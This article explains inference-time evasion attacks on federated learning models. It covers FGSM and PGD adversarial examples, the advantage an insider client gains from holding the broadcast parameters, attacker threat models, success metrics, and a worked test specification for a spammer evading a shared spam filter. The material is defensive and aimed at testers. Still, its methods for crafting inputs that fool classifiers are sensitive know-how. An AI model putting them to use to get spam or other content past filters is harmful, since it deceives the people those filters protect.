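# Inference-time attacks on federated learning models: manipulating predictions without poisoning the training

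## Federated learning and attacks on a finished model

Federated learning trains a machine-learning model on data that never leaves its owners. These owners, called clients, can be phones that each hold one person's typing history, or hospitals and banks that are not allowed to pool their records. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends the resulting changes to a central server, which merges them. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the name and the procedure that most later work starts from. By 2019, Google was using the method in its Gboard phone keyboard and Apple in its QuickType keyboard, according to the survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019).

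An inference-time attack leaves training untouched and targets inference, when the trained model makes predictions on new inputs. The attacker changes a photograph, an email or a sensor reading just enough that the model gets it wrong. Much of the literature calls this an evasion attack. It works against models from any kind of training, but the way clients train in federated learning changes who is in a position to do it well.

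### One round of federated averaging

The standard procedure, federated averaging (FedAvg), runs in rounds. At the start of round $t$, the server holds the model's parameters $w_t$, the numbers (often millions) that determine how the model turns an input into a prediction. In the broadcast step, the server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends each a full copy of $w_t$.

Each chosen client $k$ then trains locally. It takes small batches of its own examples, computes how the loss (a number that is large when predictions are wrong) would change with each parameter, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it. After one or more passes over its data it has its own version of the model, $w_{t+1}^k$, which it sends back. The server takes a weighted average:

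$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of training examples at client $k$, and $n$ is the total over the clients in the sum. If three clients with 100, 300 and 600 examples take part, their models get weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The server broadcasts $w_{t+1}$ and the next round begins.

McMahan and colleagues tested whether averaging the parameters of neural networks gives a useful model. They trained pairs of digit recognisers on separate sets of 600 images, then averaged each pair. The average was a bad model when the two had started from different random parameters, but it had a lower loss on the full training set than either model alone when they had started from the same ones. The broadcast supplies that common start in every round, so a designer could not simply drop it. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, FedAvg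 reached 85% accuracy in 2,000 rounds, while ordinary training on the pooled data needed 99,000 update steps to match it.

The number of parties that receive the parameters depends on the kind of federation. For phones and similar devices, Avent and colleagues give typical figures of 50 to 5,000 devices per round, 500 to 10,000 rounds, and 100,000 to 10 million devices taking part at some point in the training of one model. Federations of organisations usually have 2 to 100 members, most of which take part in every round.

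### Variants of the procedure

Clients' data usually differ in distribution. For example, one user may photograph dogs while another photographs receipts. Such non-IID data (not independent and identically distributed) make training with FedAvg harder, because long local training pulls each client's parameters towards a solution that suits only that client.

FedProx, which Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks*, adds a penalty for drifting away from the global model. Client $k$ minimises

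$$F_k(w) + \frac{\mu}{2}\,\lVert w - w_t \rVert^2$$

where $F_k$ is the average loss on its own data and $\mu$ sets the strength of the pull back towards $w_t$. With $\mu = 0$ and FedAvg's fixed amount of local training, the method is FedAvg again. On highly non-IID data the full method, which also accepts unfinished work from slow devices, raised test accuracy by 22 percentage points on average. It still ends with one model for everybody.

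Personalised federated learning produces a different model for each client. *Personalized Recommendation Models in Federated Settings* (2025) sorts the methods into two groups. Some train a global model first and then fine-tune it on each client's data, while others build client-specific models from the start, for example by keeping some layers of the network private. The clients' models are still related because they learned partly from the same updates.

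In vertical federated learning, the parties hold different features of the same records (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2022, *Vertical Federated Learning*). For example, a bank and a shop in the same city might hold different data about the same customers. The parties exchange intermediate results instead of parameters, and they must all contribute to every prediction as well as to training.

### Adversarial examples

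Whatever the training procedure, the attacks rest on a weakness that researchers first documented in ordinary centrally trained models. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, within a set limit, so that a model misclassifies it. The limit matters, because without one the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog and the model would be right to change its answer. The usual way to write it is

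$$\lVert x' - x \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

where $x$ is the original input, $x'$ the altered one and $\varepsilon$ the perturbation budget. The subscript denotes the max norm, which is the largest change to any single input value. Under this budget the attacker may touch every pixel, but none by more than $\varepsilon$.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the simplest recipe for using up such a budget. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, in order to lower the loss. The attacker computes the gradient with respect to the input and raises it:

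$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(w, x, y)\big)$$

$L(w, x, y)$ is the loss of the model with parameters $w$ on input $x$ with correct label $y$. The sign function keeps only the direction in which each input value should move, and each value moves by the full $\varepsilon$. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes about as much computation as one training step on one example. If the loss were a linear function of the input, no other change of at most $\varepsilon$ per value would raise it more.

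### Why tiny changes add up

Arithmetic on a linear model shows where the attack's power comes from. Suppose the model multiplies each input value by a weight, adds the products to get a score, and answers "yes" if the score is above zero. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so the model has 3,072 inputs. Suppose also that every weight is 0.01 in size, some positive and some negative, and that the budget is 8/255 on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. That is 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, or about 3% of the range.

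To lower the score, the attacker moves each input by 8/255 against the sign of its weight. Each product then falls by about 0.0003, which is nothing by itself. But all 3,072 of them fall together:

$$\frac{8}{255} \times (3072 \times 0.01) = \frac{8}{255} \times 30.72 \approx 0.96$$

If the score is the logarithm of the odds, as in logistic regression, a shift of 0.96 lowers an image's probability of "yes" from 70% to 47%, which flips the answer although no single input has changed visibly. If each input instead goes up or down by 8/255 at random, the changes mostly cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.017, roughly 55 times less. The large shift therefore depends on knowing the signs of the weights. Doubling the number of inputs, with weights of the same size, doubles the shift without a larger change to any one input.

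Goodfellow and colleagues showed the effect on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. With a budget of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, much larger than 8/255, the error rate rose to 99%. They also argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they too behave almost linearly, but that explanation has held up less well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) computed exactly where a network is linear and found that the path from an image to its adversarial version crossed many separate linear regions. The sum above is therefore a good explanation of why high-dimensional inputs are fragile, but it doesn't fully explain how deep networks behave.

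### Projected gradient descent

If the network bends between $x$ and the edge of the budget, the gradient at $x$ is only a rough guide to what happens further out. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking smaller steps and recomputing the gradient after each:

$$x^{s+1} = \Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\Big(x^{s} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(w, x^{s}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The index $s$ counts steps and $\alpha$ is the step size. $\Pi_{x,\varepsilon}$ is the projection, which returns the result to within the budget. For the max norm this is simple clipping: any value that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from the original goes back to exactly $\varepsilon$ away. A second clip keeps the values in the range that a real image can have, such as 0 to 255. (The name says "descent" although the loss goes up, because the method is descent on the negative of the loss.)

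Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the standard test. They started it from a random point inside the budget, and on CIFAR-10 they used steps of 2 and a budget of 8, both on the 0-to-255 scale. Their network had gone through adversarial training, meaning that it had learned from attacked images with their correct labels. It classified 87.3% of untouched test images correctly. With the budget unchanged, its adversarial accuracy (the share of attacked inputs still classified correctly) was 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty. Testing with only the one-step attack would have overstated adversarial accuracy by about ten points compared with twenty-step PGD.

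More effort eventually stops helping the attacker. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that an attacker who relies on gradients alone will not do much better than PGD. Their experiments support this but cannot rule out a few isolated inputs with a much higher loss.

### Reading a budget

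A value of $\varepsilon$ means little without its norm and unit. The 8 in those experiments and the 8/255 in the linear example are the same budget on two scales. Other work uses the Euclidean, or $\ell_2$, norm, which limits the overall length of the change, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared individual changes. Kim, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning*, attack federated image classifiers with an $\ell_2$ budget of 4.5.

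The two kinds of budget are hard to compare at a glance. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.7. On the same 0-to-1 scale, an attacker with a length of 4.5 could change every value by about 21/255, or switch only about twenty values from one extreme to the other. If the programmer has first rescaled the images to a standard deviation of one, as is common, 4.5 is a much smaller change to the picture.

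Budgets can also be so large that the test is no longer useful. Mądry and colleagues observed that an attacker allowed to change every pixel by more than half its range can turn any image uniform grey, which no classifier can label correctly. They also looked at handwritten digits under an $\ell_2$ budget of 4.5, the same number on a different dataset, and judged that some of the altered digits could confuse a person.

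### What the broadcast gives an attacker

Both formulas contain the model's parameters, $w$, so the attacker needs them to compute the gradient. An outsider who can only query the model as a service does not have them, and must instead train a substitute, hoping it resembles the target, or send many queries and observe the answers.

In FedAvg, the server sends a client the model's parameters as part of normal operation, so the client doesn't need to guess them. Avent and colleagues pointed out early that this broadcast step means "the model may be accessible to any malicious client", and argued that federated learning therefore has more need of defences against attackers with full knowledge of the model. For a model in a data centre, they wrote, attacks without access to the parameters may be the natural worry. Lyu, Yu and Yang (2020) repeated the argument in another survey, *Threats to Federated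 Learning*.

The usual example is a spam filter that several users train together, one of whom is a spammer. The spammer may participate honestly throughout training. Afterwards, the spammer runs the attack on the local copy until a message gets through, then sends that message to the others, whose filters are identical. Kim and colleagues call this an internal evasion attack and point out that neither the server nor the other clients can detect it during training, since the spammer can do all the work alone after training ends.

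Knowing a model's parameters can give an insider a real advantage. Outside federated learning, Mądry and colleagues attacked their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with seven steps of PGD. Accuracy fell to 50.0% when the attack used the network's own parameters, but only to 64.2% when the images were made on an independently trained copy. On models without adversarial training, this advantage can nearly vanish because attacks made on a substitute already succeed almost every time, as Kim and colleagues found for a FedAvg model on CIFAR-10.

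Avent and colleagues support the argument by reasoning from the design of the procedure, without a federated experiment. They also note that the broadcast copies are temporary products of training, and that the version users rely on comes later, after separate testing and a staged release. A phone that took part only in round 300 of 1,000 received $w_{300}$, which may differ a good deal from the final model; they call this "stale" access. An app can also hold the parameters without making them readable, and how far real apps expose them is a separate question. Personalised training weakens the argument further, since the attacker then holds a model related to the victim's rather than the victim's own. The argument hardly applies to vertical federated learning, because no party receives the others' parameters.

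### Other attacks, and a confusing name

Poisoning happens during training. The attacker corrupts the training data, or the updates that clients send to the server, to damage or steer the resulting model. Attackers also plant backdoors during training, but a backdoor changes the model's predictions only when an input contains a particular trigger, such as a small mark in the corner of an image. In a privacy attack, the attacker tries to learn something about the clients' data, such as whether a given patient's record was in the training set, rather than to cause wrong predictions.

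The third group is usually called "inference attacks", which makes the literature confusing to search. "Inference" here means inferring information about people's data, and many of these attacks happen during training. Lyu and colleagues use the term this way, call attacks on the finished model "evasion", and leave evasion out of their survey. *Quantization-Tolerant Gradient Auditing for Active Inference-Attack Detection in Federated Learning* (2026) also uses "inference attack" in this sense. It is about detecting privacy attacks during training, and that kind of defence is not evidence of protection against adversarial examples. "Evasion attack" and "adversarial example" are safer search terms.

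## Describing the attacker, the timing and the measure of success

The labels for attackers cause as much confusion as the names for attacks. Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning*, study a client that crafts adversarial examples on its own local model and sends them to other clients. They call the setting black-box when defining the attacker and grey-box when describing the experiments. A reader who sees only one label can't tell what the attacker had access to. A tester avoids this confusion by writing down, before running any tests, what the attacker knows, when it acts, what it wants and how to count its successes.

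### What the attacker knows

An attacker benefits most from knowing the final parameters of the victim's model, because it can then run PGD directly on that model. Without them, the attacker may have an older copy from an earlier round or, under personalised federated learning, its own client's related model.

Attackers who cannot read the model's parameters may still own part of the training data. They can use it to train their own surrogate model, on which they craft inputs meant for the target. Li, Gao and Wang (2024), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning*, assume this kind of attacker. They argue that an app such as Gboard encrypts or seals off its training, so a malicious user would have to break the app to get the model but would still have their own data. In their main experiments, they split the CIFAR-10 training images equally among 100 clients,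 so the attacker gets 500 images from each client it controls.

With query access, the attacker can submit inputs to the trained model and see its answers. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) separates attackers who see the model's confidence scores from those who see only the final label and so learn less from each query. The weakest attacker knows only the model's task, such as sorting spam from legitimate mail, and has to find their own data.

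An attacker's position largely determines which of these it has. *Privacy and Robustness in Federated Learning* (2020) classes the server and the clients as insiders, and eavesdroppers and users of the deployed model as outsiders. That division is too coarse here because an eavesdropper who can read a broadcast gets the parameters, while an ordinary user gets only predictions. The table below gives the usual case for each position.

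| Position | Final parameters | Older copy | Related personalised model | Training data | Query access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current client | Yes, if the operator sends clients the final model | Yes, one for each round it joined | Its own | Its own share | Yes |
| Former client | Only if the model has not changed since it left | Yes, up to its last round | Its own, as it was on leaving | Its own share | As an ordinary user |
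| Server | Yes, unless encryption hides them | Yes, every round | Only the parts that clients upload | None | Yes |
| Party in vertical inference | Its own part of the model | Its own part of the model | Does not apply | Its own features of each record | Joint predictions, with control of its own features |
| Interceptor of messages | If it can read the final broadcast | If it can read earlier broadcasts | Only the parts in readable messages | None | Only if it is also a user |
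| Outsider | No | No | No | None | If the service is open to it |

Everyone in the table knows the task, and an outsider without query access knows nothing else.

Several entries depend on how the operator built the system. A current client has the exact final model if the server sends it out at the end, as *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) describes. Otherwise, even a client in the last round has a model that is one round out of date, because it received the model before the server averaged that round's updates. The server normally sees everything that clients upload, but *An Overview of Federated Deep Learning Privacy Attacks and Defensive Strategies* (2020) mentions designs that hide the model from the server too.

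The same overview gives an attacker who sits between client and server the same powers as a malicious server. This overstates what an attacker can do after tapping only one client's connection, and it assumes the attacker can read the messages. Such an attacker is poisoning the model if they alter a client's update during training, but altering an intermediate result sent for a prediction in vertical federated learning is an inference-time attack.

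A party in vertical federated learning doesn't fit the usual categories well. *Survey on Federated Learning Threats* (2022) says it has full access to the parameters for its own features. *A Survey of Privacy Threats and Defense in Vertical Federated Learning* (2024) notes that black-box attackers in this setting may face unusual limits on the inputs they can reach, but gain from the information the parties exchange. A tester therefore has to list which features the attacker controls and which messages it sees.

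### Translating positions into white-, grey- and black-box

Kim and colleagues map the attacker's position and the training method to the three labels as follows.

| Attacker | FedAvg | Personalised training | Purely local training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | White-box | Grey-box | Black-box |
| External | Black-box | Black-box | Black-box |

Their personalised method is FedEM, in which clients jointly train several models and each client mixes them using weights fitted to its own data. An insider therefore knows much about the victim's model but does not have the model itself. Under purely local training, clients exchange nothing, so the insider's own model is only a surrogate, like one an outsider might train.

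Kim and colleagues simulate a "black-box" outsider by running FedAvg a second time from a different random seed and crafting the attack on the resulting model. This outsider is probably stronger than most, because a real one would rarely have a whole federation at its disposal.

Other authors define white-box, grey-box and black-box attackers differently. For NIST, a white-box attacker also knows the training data, and an attacker who knows the parameters but not the data is grey-box. By that definition, an insider under FedAvg is grey-box. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle*, use "grey-box" for an attacker who can inspect the model in one state, possibly an old one, and consider this the most general case in federated learning. Abad, Picek and colleagues (2022), in *On the Security & Privacy in Federated Learning*, define a black-box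 attacker as one who can query the model with any input, whereas the outsider described by Kim and colleagues sends no queries.

The mapping by Kim and colleagues suits gradient-based attacks best, because PGD requires the victim's parameters but not its training data. But a paper that uses any of these labels should also list what the attacker has.

That list should also cover the defence. NIST includes adaptive attackers in white-box testing. These attackers know what defence is in place and design the attack around it. This is often a realistic assumption in federated learning. If the clients do adversarial training themselves, every client knows about it and usually knows the budget and number of steps, since these are settings in its own training code.

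### When the attacker acts

An attack by a participant can last for months, and most of it looks like normal use of the system. The table below shows the timeline.

| Moment | What the attacker does | What it gains | What the defender can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| During training | Trains honestly and keeps its data and any model copies | One copy for each round it joins, and data that shaped the target | Ordinary updates |
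| Before training ends | Leaves early or stays | Staying brings newer copies; leaving fixes its knowledge at that round | A client that has dropped out |
| Once it has a model or data | Crafts altered inputs offline | As many attempts as its computer allows | Nothing |
| After deployment | Submits the altered inputs | The wrong predictions it wanted | The inputs, if someone keeps them |
| During continued use | Watches the answers and adjusts | Information about the model now in use | Repeated, similar queries |

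Li and colleagues give an algorithm for one version of this. The server runs ordinary federated training for a set number of rounds, and the clients the attacker controls compute their updates exactly as the others do. After training, the attacker pools these clients' data and trains a surrogate from scratch. It then crafts the changes on the surrogate and applies them to inputs for the federated model. The attacker never uses the parameters the server sent during training, which fits the assumption that the app hides them.

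Xiong and colleagues describe a different sequence. Their attacker receives the model, trains it locally and crafts inputs that fool this local version. The attacker then sends those inputs to one chosen victim or spreads them widely. A single current or former client can carry out the attack. Neither sequence poisons the training, so screening for poisoning would not detect either one.

Dropping out is also a weak warning sign. Phones often lose their connections, as Abad and colleagues point out, and in large federations most devices sit out most rounds. Leaving early disadvantages the attacker only if the model keeps changing. Li and colleagues also tested clients who take part in only some of the training.

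The age of the attacker's copy of the model depends on how the server picks clients. If the server picks 1,000 phones at random from a million in each of 1,000 rounds, a given phone takes part once on average and has a 37% chance of never taking part. An attacker who controls 100 of these phones has a 63% chance that at least one of them received the model in the last ten rounds. If a federation consists of ten hospitals that all join every round, each hospital has every version of the model. A specification should therefore give the number of clients the attacker controls, their chance of selection and the last round in which one of them took part.

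Training and deployment can also overlap, because people can use a federated model before its training has converged, as Abad and colleagues note. An attacker who is still a client then receives new versions of the filter or classifier under attack and can test old attacks on them. A former client can run these tests only by querying the deployed model.

Where the model runs determines what the defender can see after deployment. If it runs on the operator's own servers, the operator can log inputs and look for many queries that differ by a few words or pixels. NIST reports that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries per successful evasion, so a query limit has to be fairly strict to have an effect. If the model runs on each user's phone, the operator may never receive the altered input. An attacker who prepares everything offline and submits each input once leaves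 little for even an attentive operator to detect.

### What the attacker can change and what it wants

Knowledge of the model helps only an attacker who also controls some of its input. For images, testers usually let the attacker change every pixel within a perturbation budget. Other data need more rules. NIST points out that text is discrete and has to keep its meaning, and that methods made for continuous data produce impossible examples when applied to network traffic. The specification has to state which parts of the input the attacker can alter, the largest change allowed, and what must still be true of the input afterwards.

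A description of the attack also has to say at what point the attacker makes the change. In one experiment, Kim and colleagues attack a fake-news classifier by altering its input, a list of numbers representing each article. To use this attack, a forger would still have to write an article that produces the altered numbers.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to make it give a label that the attacker chose, which is harder when there are many classes. With only two classes the goals are the same, since a spam message that the filter misclassifies is one that it lets through. Some papers use these words differently. Abad and colleagues use "untargeted" for attacks that lower a model's overall performance, which suits poisoning better, and Xiong and colleagues use "targeted client" to mean the victim.

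Under FedAvg, an input that fools one client fools them all, but with personalised models the result can differ from client to client, so the number of intended victims matters. Kim and colleagues let every client attack every other client and report the average success rate. An average of 50% across ten victims could mean that half the inputs fool all ten, or that every input fools five. Either might suit an attacker sending mass email, but one who wants to get past a particular bank needs the success rate for that bank.

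### Measuring success

The basic measure is adversarial accuracy. If $x_i'$ is the altered version of input $i$, $y_i$ its correct label, $f$ the model under attack and $N$ the number of inputs, then

$$\text{adversarial accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of inputs with } f(x_i') = y_i}{N}$$

Lower accuracy under attack is better for the attacker. This measure also counts inputs that the model would have got wrong anyway, so reports should also give the model's accuracy on the same inputs without the attack.

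Clients' data differ in federated learning, so it matters whether accuracy with and without the attack is measured on the same inputs. Kim and colleagues measure ordinary accuracy on the victim's data, but adversarial accuracy on inputs made from the attacker's data. Suppose that a personalised model classifies 76% of its owner's images correctly, 50% of the attacker's unaltered images and 40% of the attacker's altered images. The alterations lower accuracy by 10 points, from 50% to 40%. Comparing 76% with 40% gives a drop of 36 points, because it also counts the 26 points lost by switching to the attacker's data. Testing the victim's model on the attacker's unaltered inputs separates the two effects and takes almost no extra work.

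Attack success rate has no single definition. Xiong and colleagues treat it as the drop in accuracy. A tester may also count wrong answers as a share of all attacked inputs, or only of those the model classified correctly before the attack. In a targeted attack, only inputs that received the chosen label should count as successes. The formula should appear next to the rate, because different formulas can give quite different percentages for the same experiment.

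When the attacker crafts inputs on a surrogate, there are two models to keep track of. Li and colleagues define four sets of inputs for this:

- $s_1$ contains the inputs that the surrogate classifies correctly before the attack.
- $s_2$ contains the inputs that the surrogate gets wrong after the attack.
- $s_3$ contains the inputs that the target classifies correctly before the attack.
- $s_4$ contains the inputs that the target gets wrong after the attack, using the versions crafted on the surrogate.

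With $|\cdot|$ for the number of inputs in a set, $\cap$ for the inputs that sets have in common and $N$ for the total, their two measures are

$$\text{transfer rate} = \frac{|s_1 \cap s_2 \cap s_3 \cap s_4|}{|s_1 \cap s_2 \cap s_3|}, \qquad \text{transfer accuracy} = 1 - \frac{|s_4|}{N}$$

Transfer accuracy is the target's accuracy on adversarial inputs made with the surrogate. The transfer rate is the share of these inputs that fool the target, counting only those that fooled the surrogate and whose original versions the target classified correctly.

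Suppose a tester attacks 1,000 inputs. The surrogate classifies 880 of them correctly before the attack and misclassifies all 880 afterwards. The target classifies 800 of those 880 correctly before the attack and misclassifies 600 of those 800 afterwards, so the transfer rate is 600/800, or 75%. The target misclassifies 700 of the 1,000 attacked inputs in total, so transfer accuracy is 300/1,000, or 30%.

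To work out the other measures from the same test, suppose that the target had 900 of the 1,000 inputs right at the start and that the 100 it had wrong stay wrong. That accounts for all 700 misses, and gives these results:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer rate | 600 of 800 | 75% |
| Transfer accuracy | 300 of 1,000 | 30% |
| Success rate as a drop in accuracy | 90% minus 30% | 60 points |
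| Success rate among inputs the target first had right | 600 of 900 | 67% |
| Success rate among all attacked inputs | 700 of 1,000 | 70% |
| Share of inputs that fooled the surrogate and that the target also gets wrong | 680 of 880 | 77% |

The last row applies to an attacker who tests every input locally and sends only those that work. The 680 inputs consist of 600 new errors and 80 that the target got wrong before the attack, which are just as useful to this attacker.

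The transfer rate measures how alike the two models' weaknesses are, while transfer accuracy measures how accurate the target is under the whole attack. Either can mislead on its own. If a weak attack fools the surrogate on only ten inputs that the target had right, and eight of them also fool the target, the transfer rate is 80% even though the attack changed perhaps eight predictions in 1,000. A target that was right only 55% of the time before the attack cannot have a high transfer accuracy, even if the attack does nothing.

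The measures can give very different results, as they did when Li and colleagues attacked federated models using surrogates trained centrally on the full training data. Transfer accuracy was nearly the same on CIFAR-10 (24%) and ImageNet200 (23%), a set of photographs in 200 classes, but the transfer rates were 72% and 54%. Training had stopped when the models reached about 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 55% on ImageNet200, so many of the ImageNet200 errors were there before the attack. The perturbation budgets also differed, at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 2/255 for ImageNet200.

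If the attacker has the victim's exact model, the transfer rate is uninformative. The surrogate and the target are then the same model, so every attack that succeeds on the surrogate also succeeds on the target, and the rate is always 100%. Adversarial accuracy is the right measure in that case.

The results also depend on the strength of the attack. Li and colleagues use ten steps of PGD without random restarts, while Xiong and colleagues run other gradient-based attacks for 100 steps. Both use a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. A comparison between two systems needs the same method, budget, number of steps and number of restarts, as well as enough inputs. With 1,000 inputs, a result of 30% has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way from the random choice of inputs alone, and differences between clients or training runs add to it.

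### A specification for a federated spam filter

Spam filters were among the first targets of evasion, and NIST traces adversarial examples against simple ones back to 2004, long before the work on deep networks. In the invented case below, 100 companies, one of them a front for a spammer, use FedAvg to train a shared spam filter, and each runs its own copy on incoming mail.

| Item | Specification |
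|---|---|
| Position | One current client out of 100, working alone |
| Knowledge | Final parameters, the code that turns messages into model inputs, the score above which the filter blocks a message, and the client's own mail; no other company's mail |
| Label | White-box, internal |
| Defence | None in the first run; if the operator adds one, the attacker knows how it works |
| Behaviour in training | Honest in every round, and stays to the end |
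| Control | Subject line and body of its own messages; no control of what the receiving server adds |
| Largest change | Ten words replaced or inserted per message |
| What must stay | The web link and a readable offer, as judged by two people who have not seen the original |
| Timing | Crafts offline after the final release, sends each message once, sees no answers |
| Goal | The filter passes spam as legitimate, at all 99 other companies |
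| Test messages | 1,000 spam messages that played no part in training and that the filter blocks when unaltered |
| Main measure | Share of the 1,000 that the filter passes after alteration, including failures to find a working change |
| Also report | Accuracy on ordinary mail, and the share of the 1,000 that passes after ten random word changes |

The test starts only from messages that the filter blocks, since a spammer has no need to alter the others. Unaltered messages therefore score 0% on the main measure, which makes it easy to read. Messages that the two readers reject count as failures. Comparing the attack with random changes shows how much of its success comes from knowing the parameters. If ten random words get 30% of the spam through and ten chosen words get 35%, the filter's problem has little to do with federated learning.

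The budget of ten words replaces the $\varepsilon$ of the image experiments, and PGD can't be used unchanged because there is no small step from one word to the next. The attacker can still use the gradient to rank the words by importance, try replacements for the most important ones, and check each candidate on its own copy of the filter.

All 100 companies have the same filter and the same blocking score, so the tester needs to run only one copy. If companies set their own blocking scores, others may block a message that barely passes at the spammer's company, so the tester should count how many companies let each message through.

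Further runs can change one item at a time. In one, the attacker leaves 50 rounds before training ends and crafts its messages on the copy it kept. The surrogate and the target now differ, so the transfer rate becomes worth reporting. In another, the attacker never joins the training but has an account at one of the companies and can send itself up to 500 test messages to see which ones arrive. If every run uses the same 1,000 messages, ten-word limit and two readers, the tester can attribute a change in the result to what the attacker knew.

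## Attacks by a participating client that holds the victim's model or a related one

A client that can read its own copy of the model needs nothing more from the federation to attack the other clients. How well an altered input fools the victim's model depends on how closely that model resembles the attacker's copy.

### From the local copy to the victim

The attacker picks an input whose correct label it knows, such as a photograph from its own data, and runs PGD on it against the local copy. Under an $\ell_2$ budget, the projection shrinks the whole change instead of clipping single values. If $\delta = x' - x$ is the change so far, the attacker replaces it with

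$$\delta \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{\varepsilon}{\lVert \delta \rVert_2}\right)$$

which leaves a change within the budget alone and scales a longer one down to length $\varepsilon$.

*pFedDef* (Kim, Singh and colleagues, 2022), an early version of the main study of this attack, used ten steps of size 0.05 and a budget of 4.0 on CIFAR-10 images. If the first step moves each of an image's 3,072 values by 0.05, the change has a length of about 2.8. A second step in the same direction makes it 5.5, over the budget, so the projection multiplies the change by 0.72. The other eight steps cannot take it past 4.0, so they only shift it towards the values where it does most damage.

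The attacker then runs the altered input through its own copy of the model and sends the input to the victim if the copy's prediction is wrong. Under FedAvg, the victim's model will make the same prediction as long as the victim's software prepares inputs in the same way, because both parties do the same calculation with the same parameters.

Under FedEM, the personalised method in the study, it is only a good sign. Client $c$ predicts with a weighted mix of jointly trained networks $h_1, \dots, h_M$:

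$$f_c(x) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \pi_{c,m}\, h_m(x)$$

The weights $\pi_{c,m}$ add up to one. Suppose there are three networks, with weights 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 for the attacker and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 for the victim. In both mixes, the correct class leads a particular wrong class by 2 points. PGD on the attacker's mix works mainly against the first network, cutting the lead by 5 points there, 2 in the second network and 1 in the third. The lead in the attacker's mix falls by 0.8 × 5 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.3 points, so its prediction changes. The lead in the victim's mix falls by only 0.1 × 5 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.5 points, so its prediction stays the same.

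### Measurements on undefended models

Kim and colleagues published the final version of their study at the AISTATS conference in 2023. They say they were the first to measure how well such inputs transfer between clients under different training methods.

On CIFAR-10, 40 clients trained MobileNetV2, a compact image network designed for phones. Under FedEM, each client mixed three of these networks. To make the data non-IID, the researchers sorted the ten classes into three groups and divided each group's images unevenly among the clients. For CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, they took a more realistic split from a federated benchmark and combined four yes-or-no labels (smiling, male, eyeglasses, hat) into 16 classes. For the Fake News dataset, the language model BERT turned each article into a list of numbers, which a small network classified. The attack was ten steps of PGD, with an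 $\ell_2$ budget of 4.5 for the images.

| Dataset | Training | Accuracy without attack | Adversarial accuracy, internal attacker | Adversarial accuracy, external attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FedAvg | 93% | 0% | 2% |
| CIFAR-10 | FedEM | 76% | 13% | 21% |
| CIFAR-10 | Local only | 38% | 33% | 38% |
| CelebA | FedAvg | 78% | 0% | 13% |

An insider under FedAvg defeated the model completely on both image datasets. Being an insider helped more on CelebA, where an outsider left the FedAvg model with 13% accuracy, than on CIFAR-10, where the outsider did almost as well as the insider. FedEM still classified 13% of the insider's images correctly, but this is close to the 10% that a model would score on ten equally common classes by always giving the same answer. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern on Fake News.

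Related experiments give a sense of how stable these figures are. Kim, Madaan and colleagues tested all three training methods on CelebA in *Grey-Box Defense for Personalized Federated Learning*. They also ran the attack on CIFAR-100, which has 100 image classes, and on MovieLens, where the model sorts users into five groups by their film ratings. Each cell in the next table gives accuracy without the attack, then under an internal attack.

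| Experiment | FedAvg | FedEM | Local only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, early version, budget 4.0 | 81%, 0% | 84%, 10% | 52%, 38% |
| CIFAR-100, 50 clients | 31%, 1% | 34%, 3% | 29%, 4% |
| CelebA, early version | 80%, 1% | 85%, 13% | 57%, 19% |
| MovieLens | 51%, 0% | 64%, 10% | 59%, 12% |

The FedAvg result is the same in every case, as expected when attacker and victim share one model. FedEM's accuracy under attack is also steady, at 10% to 13% outside CIFAR-100. Accuracy without the attack varies much more. FedEM was slightly more accurate than FedAvg in the early CIFAR-10 experiment but 17 points less accurate in the final version. The results therefore support the claim that personalisation alone gives little protection, but they don't show how much it raises or lowers ordinary accuracy.

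### More steps, more attackers and more local training

The number of attack steps matters most when each step is small. The early CelebA experiment used a step size of 0.01. On images of 50 by 50 pixels with three colour values each, one step changes 7,500 values and has a length of about 0.87, so PGD needs at least six steps to reach a budget of 4.5. Further steps improve the direction of the change. They cannot lower the accuracy of a FedAvg model that is already at 0%, and against a personalised model they may fit the input more tightly to the attacker's own mix without doing more harm to the victim's. A tester should record the victim's accuracy after, for example, 10, 50 and 100 steps.

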